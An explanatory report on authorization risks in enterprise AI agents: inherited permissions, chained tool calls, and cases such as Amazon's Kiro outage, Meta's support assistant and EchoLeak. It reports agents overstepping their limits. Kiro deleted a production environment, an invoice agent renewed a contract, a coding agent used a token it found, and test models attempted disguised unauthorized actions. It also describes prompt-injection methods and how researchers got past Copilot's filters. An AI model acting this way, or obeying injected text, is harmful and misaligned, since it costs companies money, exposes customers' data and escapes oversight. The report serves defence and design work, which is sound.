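# Inherited permissions, chained tool calls and irreversible actions in enterprise AI agents

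## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what can it reach?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling software tools to carry out a task. An enterprise agent is an agent that a company has connected to its own systems, such as mail, customer records, source code, cloud servers and payments. Each request the agent sends to one of these systems, such as a database query, a refund or an email, is a tool call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, lists mostly routine office uses: managing calendars, drafting policy documents, analysing security data and releasing software.

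An enterprise AI agent can act directly on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to act on them. Companies often let an agent use an employee's permissions or give it broader permissions of its own. The agent carries results from one system into the next, often with no check on the whole sequence, and some of the changes it makes are irreversible. Older business software could do all of this too, but its developers wrote its steps in advance.

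### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work the same way in outline:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs.
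3. If the model has requested a tool call, ordinary software executes it: it queries the database, posts the refund or sends the mail.
4. The software appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing, now longer, back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls before the user gets a reply. Each round adds text to the prompt from the round before (Codex condenses the prompt only when it nears the model's length limit). A line from a stranger's email that entered the prompt at the second call may therefore still influence the model when it chooses the ninth.

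The model produces only text, and a layer of software that engineers call the harness carries out any action on a database or bank account. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the system around the model must decide whether a proposed action may go ahead, treating the model's output as only one input to that decision.

The natural point to check an action is between its proposal and its execution, but a harness may not include a check there. In Codex, for example, the built-in restrictions on file and network access cover only the tool that runs commands on the user's machine. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

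### What the receiving system checks

A payments system restricts who can use it, so the harness, or a separate credential store, attaches a token to the call. This kind of token is a digital credential that lets whoever presents it use a system, and is unrelated to the units of text, also called tokens, that a model processes. The model does not need to see the credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to keep credentials out of the text the model reads, which makes them harder to leak. This does not prevent misuse, because the harness will still attach the token to a request that the model should not have made.

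Most such tokens follow OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another without the owner's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets the rules for the common type, the bearer token. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it in the same ways as any other holder. The receiving server serves the request if the token is valid. It refuses if the request is malformed, the token has expired, its issuer has revoked it, or its scope is too narrow.

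A scope is the list of things a token allows, such as reading mail or sending it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending email does not record the task, the recipient or the permitted content. The receiving system may add its own rules, such as a limit on payments, but that limit checks the amount and not the reason for paying.

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. A valid token identifies the requester fairly well but specifies only coarsely what the requester may do.

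An example in OpenAI's guide shows the difference. An agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, so each system involved could accept the payment. But the company asked the agent to process invoices, not to take on a new contract. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and taken it to a manager, and conventional software would have stopped because renewal fell outside its rules.

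*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the connected tools an agent can call and what it is authorized to do. The paper defines a *grant* as the part of a user's authority that passes to the agent for a task, under stated conditions and within company policy, and an *approval* as a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step. Neither automatically covers the next step. For instance, access to a document need not include authority to send it to anyone.

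Many agents present a token that belongs to a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. Companies have long used such accounts for software that does the same job with the same resources every time. An agent chooses its operations as it runs, which makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to set the minimum access for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

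An agent's access tends to grow over time. Microsoft guidance from July 2026 describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants it more access than anyone had intended.

### How agents connect to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It has three parts: a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It creates the clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a mail search or a refund function. According to the official MCP documentation, the host is responsible for consent and the user's authorization decisions. Servers receive only the information they need and cannot read the whole conversation or inspect one another.

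That isolation is sensible for confidentiality, but the server that pays out a refund has no access to the email that prompted it, so only the host has access to the whole sequence.

MCP is now ordinary infrastructure. In July 2026 its maintainers reported that the main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The version they released that day lets a server pause a call to ask the user for confirmation. It also puts the tool's name in the header of each request, so that a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and tools, can allow or refuse a call without opening the message. The header is useful for blocking a tool altogether but much less useful for judging how an agent uses it, since the header is the same for a $5 refund and a $5,000 one.

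The best public evidence of what agents can reach comes from MCP servers. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 tools that developers had published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026 into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. Software development accounted for 67% of all the tools and 90% of downloads. Most of the tools that change things did medium-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

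Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe actual calls. The count also covers only public servers, so it misses connections that companies build privately for their own systems. The shift from reading to acting is large enough that it is probably real, but the percentages are only a rough guide to what happens inside companies.

A list of tool names can also understate an agent's reach. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can open the files with a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a tool that runs code and holds the right credential. If a company removes only the Drive tool, the agent can still open the files with the other two.

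OpenAI's guide offers a more practical measure, the *maximum completed effect*, which is the most consequential thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Reading data also counts as an effect, because a company cannot always undo a disclosure.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The outsider needs no account on the company's systems. For example, a job applicant can put hidden text in a CV so that a screening model recommends an interview.

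In December 2025, David C explained the underlying weakness for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers fixed this by passing the text in a form that the database engine can never treat as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in the prompt, including both the company's instructions and the stranger's email.

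David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate the attack completely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Developers have since made the attack much harder. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attack on its model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

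How reassuring that is depends on what the agent can do. A 2% failure rate may be tolerable in a tool that summarises web pages, but it is harder to accept in one that moves money, particularly as an attacker can email a company more than fifteen times. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about the problem since 2022, accepts that the training works. He still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out that a cleverer one could succeed.

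### A refund

In a hypothetical case, an accounts clerk asks an agent to settle a customer's complaint. The agent has tools to read the mailbox, look up customer records, issue refunds and send email. Company policy allows the clerk to refund up to $500, but the agent works through a service account that may refund up to $10,000, because supervisors use the same agent for larger cases.

Ordinarily, nothing goes wrong. The customer emails to say that the company charged her twice for a $180 order. The agent reads her email, finds the second charge in her record, refunds $180 and writes to tell her, all of which the clerk could have done herself.

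Now suppose the email contains a demand for $4,000, and the complaint, or an instruction hidden in it, leads the model to propose a refund of that size. The harness attaches the service account's token, which is valid and covers refunds. The amount is below $10,000, so the payments system issues the refund. The clerk's $500 limit does not apply because the request reached the payments system under the service account's name, not hers.

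*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for authorization in enterprise agents, is based on the observation that such agents typically hold far broader access than any one requester has a right to. Its main example is an accounts-payable agent. What a requester may access often depends on approvals, ownership or the current version of a policy, which are recorded in business systems rather than in the request.

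The example raises three questions for the company, the first being whether a refund uses the clerk's authority or the service account's. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mixture of the two.

Tool calls that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. If a clerk is allowed to look up customer records and send email, an agent with the clerk's permissions can look up a record and then email it to a stranger.

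The company may recover a mistaken refund if the customer cooperates, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a record that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

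## Whose permissions does an agent act with?

The refund agent worked through a service account. The company could instead have let it work under the clerk's own login or that of the employee who built it. Both are forms of permission inheritance, in which an agent acts with the access rights of a person who uses it, built it or runs it. Companies use all of these arrangements, sometimes within a single agent.

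### Borrowing the employee's rights

Under what Microsoft calls delegated access, an employee signs in and the agent obtains a token in her name. In Entra, Microsoft's login service, she controls which of her rights pass to the agent. The agent cannot do anything for her that her own account is not permitted to do.

The receiving system treats the employee as the one making the request, which can weaken the rules that administrators write for agents. Entra lets a company restrict agents' access, for instance by allowing only agents it has approved. The restriction does not cover an agent acting on a user's behalf, because the user is then the subject of the token, the party whose rights the system checks. Microsoft's documentation was changed to clarify this, according to EntraDiff, which tracks such changes. An administrator who had blocked unapproved agents might well have assumed that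 the rule also covered agents acting for users.

Logs can also make it hard to tell an agent's actions from an employee's. Microsoft now marks agents' sign-ins, but an investigator may have to search four types of log to find them, because agents sometimes sign in with a user's permissions and sometimes with their own. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, adds a marker to every call that comes through the MCP servers it operates, so a company can forbid an agent to do something that it allows the same employee to do by hand. Companies that run their own MCP servers have to write code to add a marker, according to AWS News (2026). If they don't, and an agent deletes a database, the log may show only that an employee deleted it.

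The main weakness of this arrangement is that the agent often inherits all of the employee's current access, including rights left over from a previous role or a finished project.

### Giving the agent its own account

An agent can instead have its own credentials and permissions. Microsoft considers this ideal for work that needs no user, such as scheduled tasks and monitoring. The receiving system identifies the agent as the caller and correctly logs the action under the agent's identity.

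The log may not show which employee made a request. Teleport, which sells access-control software for this problem, gives the example of a sales database behind an agent that serves several employees. One should see only her own customers, another needs his whole team's, and a third should have no access, but the database receives the same request from the same agent each time. The company using the agent must either give its account enough access for the most senior user or restrict it so tightly that it slows everyone down. In the refund example, the company had chosen broad access.

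AWS guidance describes a way around this, in which a company creates a separate role for each type of agent. An agent working for a user includes the user's details in the token but never takes over the user's credentials. The receiving system can then identify both the agent and the user, though someone still has to configure it to check both.

Agents can inherit permissions from a template as well as from a person. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes a template, called a blueprint, that administrators can set up so that each new agent inherits its scopes without a consent prompt. This is practical for a company that often creates and retires agents, but every agent made from the blueprint also inherits any scope that is too broad. An agent may also use a credential that nobody assigned to it, as a coding agent did with a token it found at the software company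 PocketOS.

### Keeping the builder's credentials

Many companies let employees build agents with little or no programming. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for this, a builder can connect a tool with her own credentials. Microsoft (2026) warns, in a review of ten common configuration mistakes, that every user of the agent then inherits her permissions. The receiving system treats each call as the builder's, even if she is away at the time. Her name is also likely to appear in its log unless someone has added a marker.

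If a supervisor builds the refund agent this way, a clerk who uses it gets the supervisor's $10,000 limit. The arrangement also weakens separation of duties, the rule that the person who requests a payment must not also approve it. A clerk could request a refund and then have the agent approve it with the supervisor's rights.

Stored credentials also outlast the reason for storing them. People can still call a published agent that nobody has used for weeks, and an agent can keep running after its builder has left the company. In Microsoft's example, the builder of a help desk agent connects it to a customer database and lets people use it without signing in, reasoning that only colleagues have the link. By Microsoft's count, that agent contains more than half of the ten mistakes.

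Copilot Studio normally sets tools to use the credentials of whoever is using the agent, and warns builders who switch a tool to their own credentials. Builders can still make the switch unless an administrator removes the option. Microsoft cautions that removing it stops agents that run on a schedule or in the background, because no user is present to sign in. Builders' credentials probably remain in use partly because they are a quick way to keep an agent running unattended.

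### Permissions nobody uses

Most employees hold permissions they have never used. An engineer's role may allow her to delete a production database, the live copy that customers depend on. She may not know this, and if she does, she would still have to look up the command, and she would probably hesitate and ask a colleague first. The company has been relying on that hesitation, although no security policy lists it as a control.

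An agent removes most of that protection. It may choose any available tool or permission that would solve its problem, even one that nobody at the company has ever used. Text from an outsider can also push it towards a permission that the employee had forgotten. According to AWS News, AWS advises builders to assume that an agent could use everything they grant it, at machine speed and without human judgment. They should therefore set permissions by how much damage they could accept as well as by what the agent is for.

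AWS offers an MCP server that lets an agent call more than 15,000 operations on its cloud, subject to the agent's permissions. An engineer regularly uses a small fraction of those operations, but her role may allow many more. AWS built its controls after customers asked for agents to work with their existing permissions, so that they would not have to design a separate set for AI. However, an agent that reuses an engineer's role also gets every permission she doesn't use.

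The risk from a permission is roughly the chance that someone misuses it multiplied by the damage that would follow. If an employee never uses a permission, the chance is close to zero, so even a dangerous one adds little risk. When an agent takes over the role, the potential damage stays the same but the chance of misuse goes up. Ten years without misuse by employees therefore doesn't show that the role is safe for an agent.

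### The refund as a problem in sets

Let U be the set of actions the clerk may take and A the set the agent's service account may take. Both include reading the mailbox, looking up customer records and sending email. U includes refunds up to $500, and A includes refunds up to $10,000. Suppose the clerk can also change suppliers' bank details, a right she kept from an earlier job, but the agent's account cannot.

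A company can let an agent act with the user's permissions (U), the agent's own permissions (A), their union (U ∪ A, everything that either the user or the agent may do) or their intersection (U ∩ A, only what both may do).

| Proposed action | U | A | U ∪ A | U ∩ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $180 for a double charge | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Refund $4,000 | refused | allowed | allowed | refused |
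| Change a supplier's bank details | allowed | refused | allowed | refused |
| Refund $12,000 | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Refund $450 on an invented complaint | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

U applies when the agent borrows the clerk's login, and A when it uses the service account. Few companies would choose the union deliberately, but they can easily end up with it. If an agent holds the clerk's token for some systems and the service account's token for others, and can use whichever one works, it can do everything that either of them can. It could then change a supplier's bank details and issue a $4,000 refund, although neither the clerk nor the service account could do both.

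Under the intersection rule, an action goes ahead only if both the user and the agent are allowed to take it. The refund limit is therefore the lower of the user's limit and the agent's, which is $500 when the clerk uses the agent. A supervisor with a $10,000 limit could use the same agent to refund $10,000. The clerk cannot use the agent to exceed her own authority, and the agent does not gain her leftover right over bank details.

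Delegated access comes close to meeting this rule when a company sets it up carefully. The token carries only the rights the user has passed on, and the receiving system rejects anything the user could not do herself. The rule cannot be applied with a plain service account, because the payments system cannot identify the clerk and so cannot look up her limit.

Unattended work is harder. If an agent processes refunds overnight with no user signed in, U is empty, so the intersection is empty too and the agent can do nothing. The company has to either name a person whose limits will apply or write a separate limit for the job. The second option brings back the problem of deciding how much access the service account should have.

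The last row of the table shows a gap in the intersection rule. A customer invents a complaint, or hides an instruction in an email, and the agent proposes a $450 refund. The clerk and the agent are both allowed to issue that refund, so the rule permits it. A token limited to one customer and one order would allow less misuse, though a false claim about that order could still succeed.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

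The intersection rule also does nothing when the user and the agent hold the same rights. An interruption at AWS in December 2025 appears to have been such a case, although Amazon and the press disagree about its cause.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro determined that it should "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which was normally required for such a change.

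In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with none. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

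They also disagree about a second outage. The Financial Times reported that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages, and Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the remaining dispute is about which part of the company was affected.

In both accounts, a single AWS service failed in mid-December while an engineer was using Kiro, and the permissions in use were broader than anyone had intended. Both also report that AWS afterwards required peer review for access to production systems. Amazon calls the interruption brief, but its rebuttal does not specifically dispute the reports that it lasted 13 hours or that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

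Amazon has a good point about the role, since the engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand. But "user error" and "AI error" are hard to separate when the agent works with the user's permissions, because any mistake in the permissions set for the engineer's role also applies to the agent. The public record doesn't show whether an engineer working alone would have deleted the environment to solve the problem. Peer review addresses the missing approval the employees described, and a second reviewer could have stopped a bad change from either the engineer or Kiro.

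### Hardy's compiler

Long before AI agents, programmers had trouble with software that held more authority than its users. The standard account, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, where Tymshare had given it permission to write. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

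The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, solely so that it could write its statistics. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became dangerous when Tymshare later gave the compiler a permission for an unrelated purpose.

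Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in its home directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too and the list would keep growing. Tymshare eventually added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some of its programs needed more than two.

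Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, a customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

Hardy's story also shows a drawback of the intersection rule. The rule would have protected the billing records, because the customer could not write to them. It would also have blocked the legitimate recording of statistics, because the customer could not write to that file either. A refund agent might similarly need to check a list of suspected fraudsters that clerks cannot read. The company would have to make an exception for that check, and the agent would again have a right that its user lacks. The exception is safer if ordinary code performs the check and returns only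 a yes or no, so that the list never enters the prompt.

### A formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem precisely. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. When an agent accesses a target on behalf of a logged-in user, it is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

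In the notation of the refund example, the action is in A but not in U, so the intersection rule blocks it. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. She has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it meets the condition.

The confused deputy condition is much easier to check than most of the framework. Under the framework, detecting a prompt injection requires knowing which text led the model to act and whether the action serves the user's goal. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would return those answers, but acknowledge that real systems can only approximate them. Checking the confused deputy condition requires only the user's identity and an up-to-date record of permissions, both of which a company should already have.

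The paper is less clear about which of its security rules a confused deputy breaks. It names source authorization, the rule that instructions must come from a trusted source. But its formula for that rule only tests whether the source has logged in, and the employee asking for salaries has. Her query would instead break data isolation, which requires permission for each flow of information, because the agent sends the query to a database that she may not access. A company that implemented only the formula for source authorization would therefore let the query through.

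The condition also treats access as all or nothing. Because the clerk has access to refunds, the condition would not cover the $4,000 refund unless the company treated refunds above $500 as a separate target. The $450 refund made on a hidden instruction would still not count, because the clerk could have issued it herself. Siu and colleagues would classify it as an indirect prompt injection, since an untrusted source prompted an action that did not serve the user's goal. David C's description of the model as a confusable deputy also covers this case, because the agent used the clerk's authority for a stranger.

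### What agent frameworks check

Developers often build agents with frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for the agent loop. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public source code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit covers whether each framework checks the values in the model's proposed tool call against a fixed policy before running the call, and refuses to run it if the check fails.

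All three let a developer choose which tools the agent can see, but none checked the values against such a policy by default. A framework may verify that a refund amount is a number, but that check would accept $4,000 as well as $180. The Stripe toolkit also lets developers limit the agent through restricted keys, but within those limits it passes on the amount and customer the model chose. The audit did not cover Stripe's own remote MCP server, which may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not report these findings as vulnerabilities, since the frameworks leave authorization to the companies that use them.

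Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call to stand in for a compromised model's output and redirect a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. LangChain's default code ran the call against a simulated payments system and changed the payout account. LlamaIndex's default code had the same gap.

Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a checkpoint built for the study, which refused it because the account was not on an approved list. ScopeGate also refuses calls that use a tool its policy does not mention, exceed a maximum amount, or lack a label that prevents the same payment from running twice. It contains no language model. The company writes the policy and keeps it where the agent cannot change it.

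ScopeGate blocked all 48 unauthorized calls designed to slip past it. In a further test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed ones and two harmless ones, and ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but a sample this small is statistically compatible with a checkpoint that wrongly refuses about a quarter of legitimate calls. The same person designed the checkpoint and most of the attacks, so outside testers might find gaps that the designer missed.

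Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when someone had disguised it as part of the task. The twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for high volumes of work, did so in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the fifteen flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. These figures count attempts in a closed test environment, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that a company choosing a cheaper model has more need of a check outside the model.

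ScopeGate, as the paper describes it, would not necessarily stop the $4,000 refund. Its ceiling applies to the refund tool, so if the company sets it at $10,000 to accommodate supervisors, the clerk's agent can also issue refunds up to that amount. To prevent this, the company would need to load a different policy for each user, which requires the checkpoint to identify the user the agent is acting for.

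### Meta's support assistant

According to 404 Media, Meta announced in March 2026 that its AI support assistant would serve all Facebook and Instagram accounts and be able to reset passwords. Its users were members of the public, not employees, but it too had a power that the person talking to it might have no right to use.

Between 17 April and 31 May, outsiders used the Instagram recovery system to reset passwords on other people's accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the system sent reset links without checking that the email address supplied with the request matched the one on the account. The intruders may have been able to read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, although Meta did not know what, if anything, they had read. Some may also have reached linked Facebook and Threads accounts, according to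 Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026).

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a security blog's description of the case as a textbook confused deputy. The description fits because a stranger has no right to reset someone else's password, but the system does, and it used that power for the stranger. The article also calls the case a prompt injection, which fits less well. Meta says the assistant worked as intended and the fault lay in separate code. If so, no one needed to hide instructions in content the model would read, and a model better at resisting manipulation might not have prevented the attack.

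The intersection rule is unusually hard to apply to account recovery. An owner who has lost her password cannot sign in, so at first the system cannot distinguish her from an impostor. Whoever makes the request must prove ownership before the system can determine their rights. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the address already on file or to a device the owner has verified.

Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made potentially affected users authenticate again. It later told users that it had fixed the bug.

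The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a figure Meta supplied. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported "at least" 20,225, but Meta's explanation suggests the true number may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because the rightful owners may have opened some of the accounts after a reset. SecurityWeek reported the same caveat for the national total.

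The figure is an upper bound only for the group that Meta counted: users whose passwords someone reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. The figure leaves out accounts where an outsider reset the password but could not log in. Meta dates the breach from 17 April, but hackers had known of the flaw since March, according to 404 Media as cited by MacRumors (2026), so the figure may also miss earlier cases.

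Two-factor authentication appears to have protected the accounts that used it. The hackers said that their method failed against protected accounts, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and Meta's letter describes successful logins only where the owner had not turned the protection on. Early reports disagreed about this. MacRumors wrote that the attack appeared to have bypassed two-factor authentication in some cases, and The Decoder wrote that the attack had bypassed it entirely.

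A 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) reconciles most of this. Outsiders could trigger password resets on protected accounts but could not get into them. TechRepublic's *Meta Instagram Recovery Flaw Exposed More Than 20,000 Accounts* noted that Meta had not publicly said whether the flaw could have affected any protected accounts. Still, the attackers admitted that they could not defeat the protection, which is fairly strong evidence that it worked, because they had good reason to boast if they could. The support system could send a password reset link to the wrong person, but it could not supply the second proof of identity that Instagram required at login.

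## How can permitted tool calls add up to a forbidden result?

The refund agent is allowed to look up customer records and send email, but company policy forbids sending one customer's record to a stranger. The records system checks that the agent may read the record, and the mail system checks that it may send a message, but neither checks whether the message contains the record.

A tool-call chain is a sequence of tool calls in which the result of one feeds the next. A company can permit every call in a chain and still get a result it forbids. For example, an agent may send private data to an outside channel, combine harmless facts into a sensitive one, or pass its task to a more powerful agent.

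### A rule about flows

The company's policy on customer records restricts the movement of information from a source to a destination. The policy is a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a source the agent can read and a destination it can write to. A run of the agent breaks the policy if the agent obtains information from the source in a forbidden pair and later sends some of it to that pair's destination.

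For the refund agent, F pairs each customer's record with every outside address except that customer's own. The agent may email Ms Reed, a customer, about her order, but may not email her details to anyone else outside the company.

Most permission systems instead use a list of allowed calls, P. A system that checks calls one at a time allows a run if every call in it is on P. No choice of P can express the flow rule, as three short runs show.

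| Run | Permission list | Flow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Ms Reed's phone number for the clerk | allowed | allowed |
| Email a courier, repeating back a phone number from the courier's own message | allowed | allowed |
| Look up Ms Reed's phone number, then email it to the courier | allowed | refused |

The lookup and the email each have a legitimate use, so both must be on the list. The last run consists of those same two calls, so the list allows it too. Inspecting its email more closely would not help, because that email could match the harmless one word for word and differ only in where the agent got the number.

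The company could remove email from the list, but then the agent could not confirm refunds. Alternatively, the company could restrict email to approved recipients, which works well for an agent that writes to only a few addresses. But the refund agent writes to customers, and the right customer depends on which record it has just read, so the check has to take earlier calls into account. In MCP, only the host has access to the whole sequence of calls.

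Siu and colleagues define an action as secure or insecure depending on its context, which includes every earlier action and its result. The same disclosure can be good customer service in one context and a privacy violation in another.

Permitted calls can add up to a forbidden result without an attacker. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) defines the threat as the policy violations that emerge when individually authorized calls combine, rather than as a particular adversary. A courier might ask in good faith for Ms Reed's number to arrange a delivery, and a helpful agent might supply it. But an attacker can make such a sequence of calls much more likely by writing text that the agent will read.

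### Private data, untrusted content and an outside channel

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that are dangerous together:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data away.

Untrusted content lets the attacker give the agent instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the outside channel sends that data to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. The refund agent has all three because it reads customer records and strangers' emails and can send mail. A mailbox tool that can both read and send has all three by itself.

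A company that reviews tools one at a time can miss the danger, because it comes from combining them. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the reported cases in their own products, usually by closing the channel that could send data outside. They cannot do the same for a combination that a customer has assembled, and MCP encourages customers to mix tools from different sources. The outside channel is also easy to overlook, because any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link may be able to send data out.

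The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can do other kinds of harm without an outside channel. For example, a hidden instruction can trigger a $4,000 refund if the agent reads untrusted content and has a refund tool. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* covers such cases by expanding the first element to include the power to modify systems as well as read them, and by making the third element autonomous action without approval. This version covers more kinds of harm, but it is less useful for telling agents apart, because most agents that do useful work unattended would meet all three conditions.

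### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. To answer an employee's question, it searches material she can open, including her mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text could enter the same prompt as the company's internal files.

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported a flaw in this arrangement to Microsoft. Aim named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that a single email could cause Copilot to pass sensitive internal data to an outside server. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Copilot only had to retrieve it while answering one of her questions.

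Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directed the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot's protections controlled which files the employee could open, but they did not reliably stop an outsider's email from determining what happened to those files' contents.

Microsoft also had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that limited the sites from which the page could load images. Aim's researchers got past all three. The browser policy allowed some Microsoft services that could relay a request to an outside server, so checking the request's immediate destination didn't show where it would end up.

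Okta, which sells authorization software, describes EchoLeak as a case in which every action was authorized and only the combination did harm. Copilot did have permission to search the employee's files, but the description is less accurate about how the data got out, because the researchers had to defeat filters that Microsoft had built to stop data leaving.

The employee's browser sent the data while displaying Copilot's answer. This was not a tool call either, so checking tool calls against a list of permitted ones would have found no outgoing call to refuse. OpenAI makes a related point that requiring a person to approve each reply an agent drafts to customers controls the sending of those replies, but does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path.

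There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real company. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports Microsoft's statement that Aim had reported the flaw before it affected customers. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted customers. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, so these statements probably all depend partly on its records.

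The same entry gives two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft and the database's scorers disagreed about whether the flaw crossed a security boundary, since only Microsoft counted the damage as extending beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft also included a limited risk of tampering, which the database's score leaves out.

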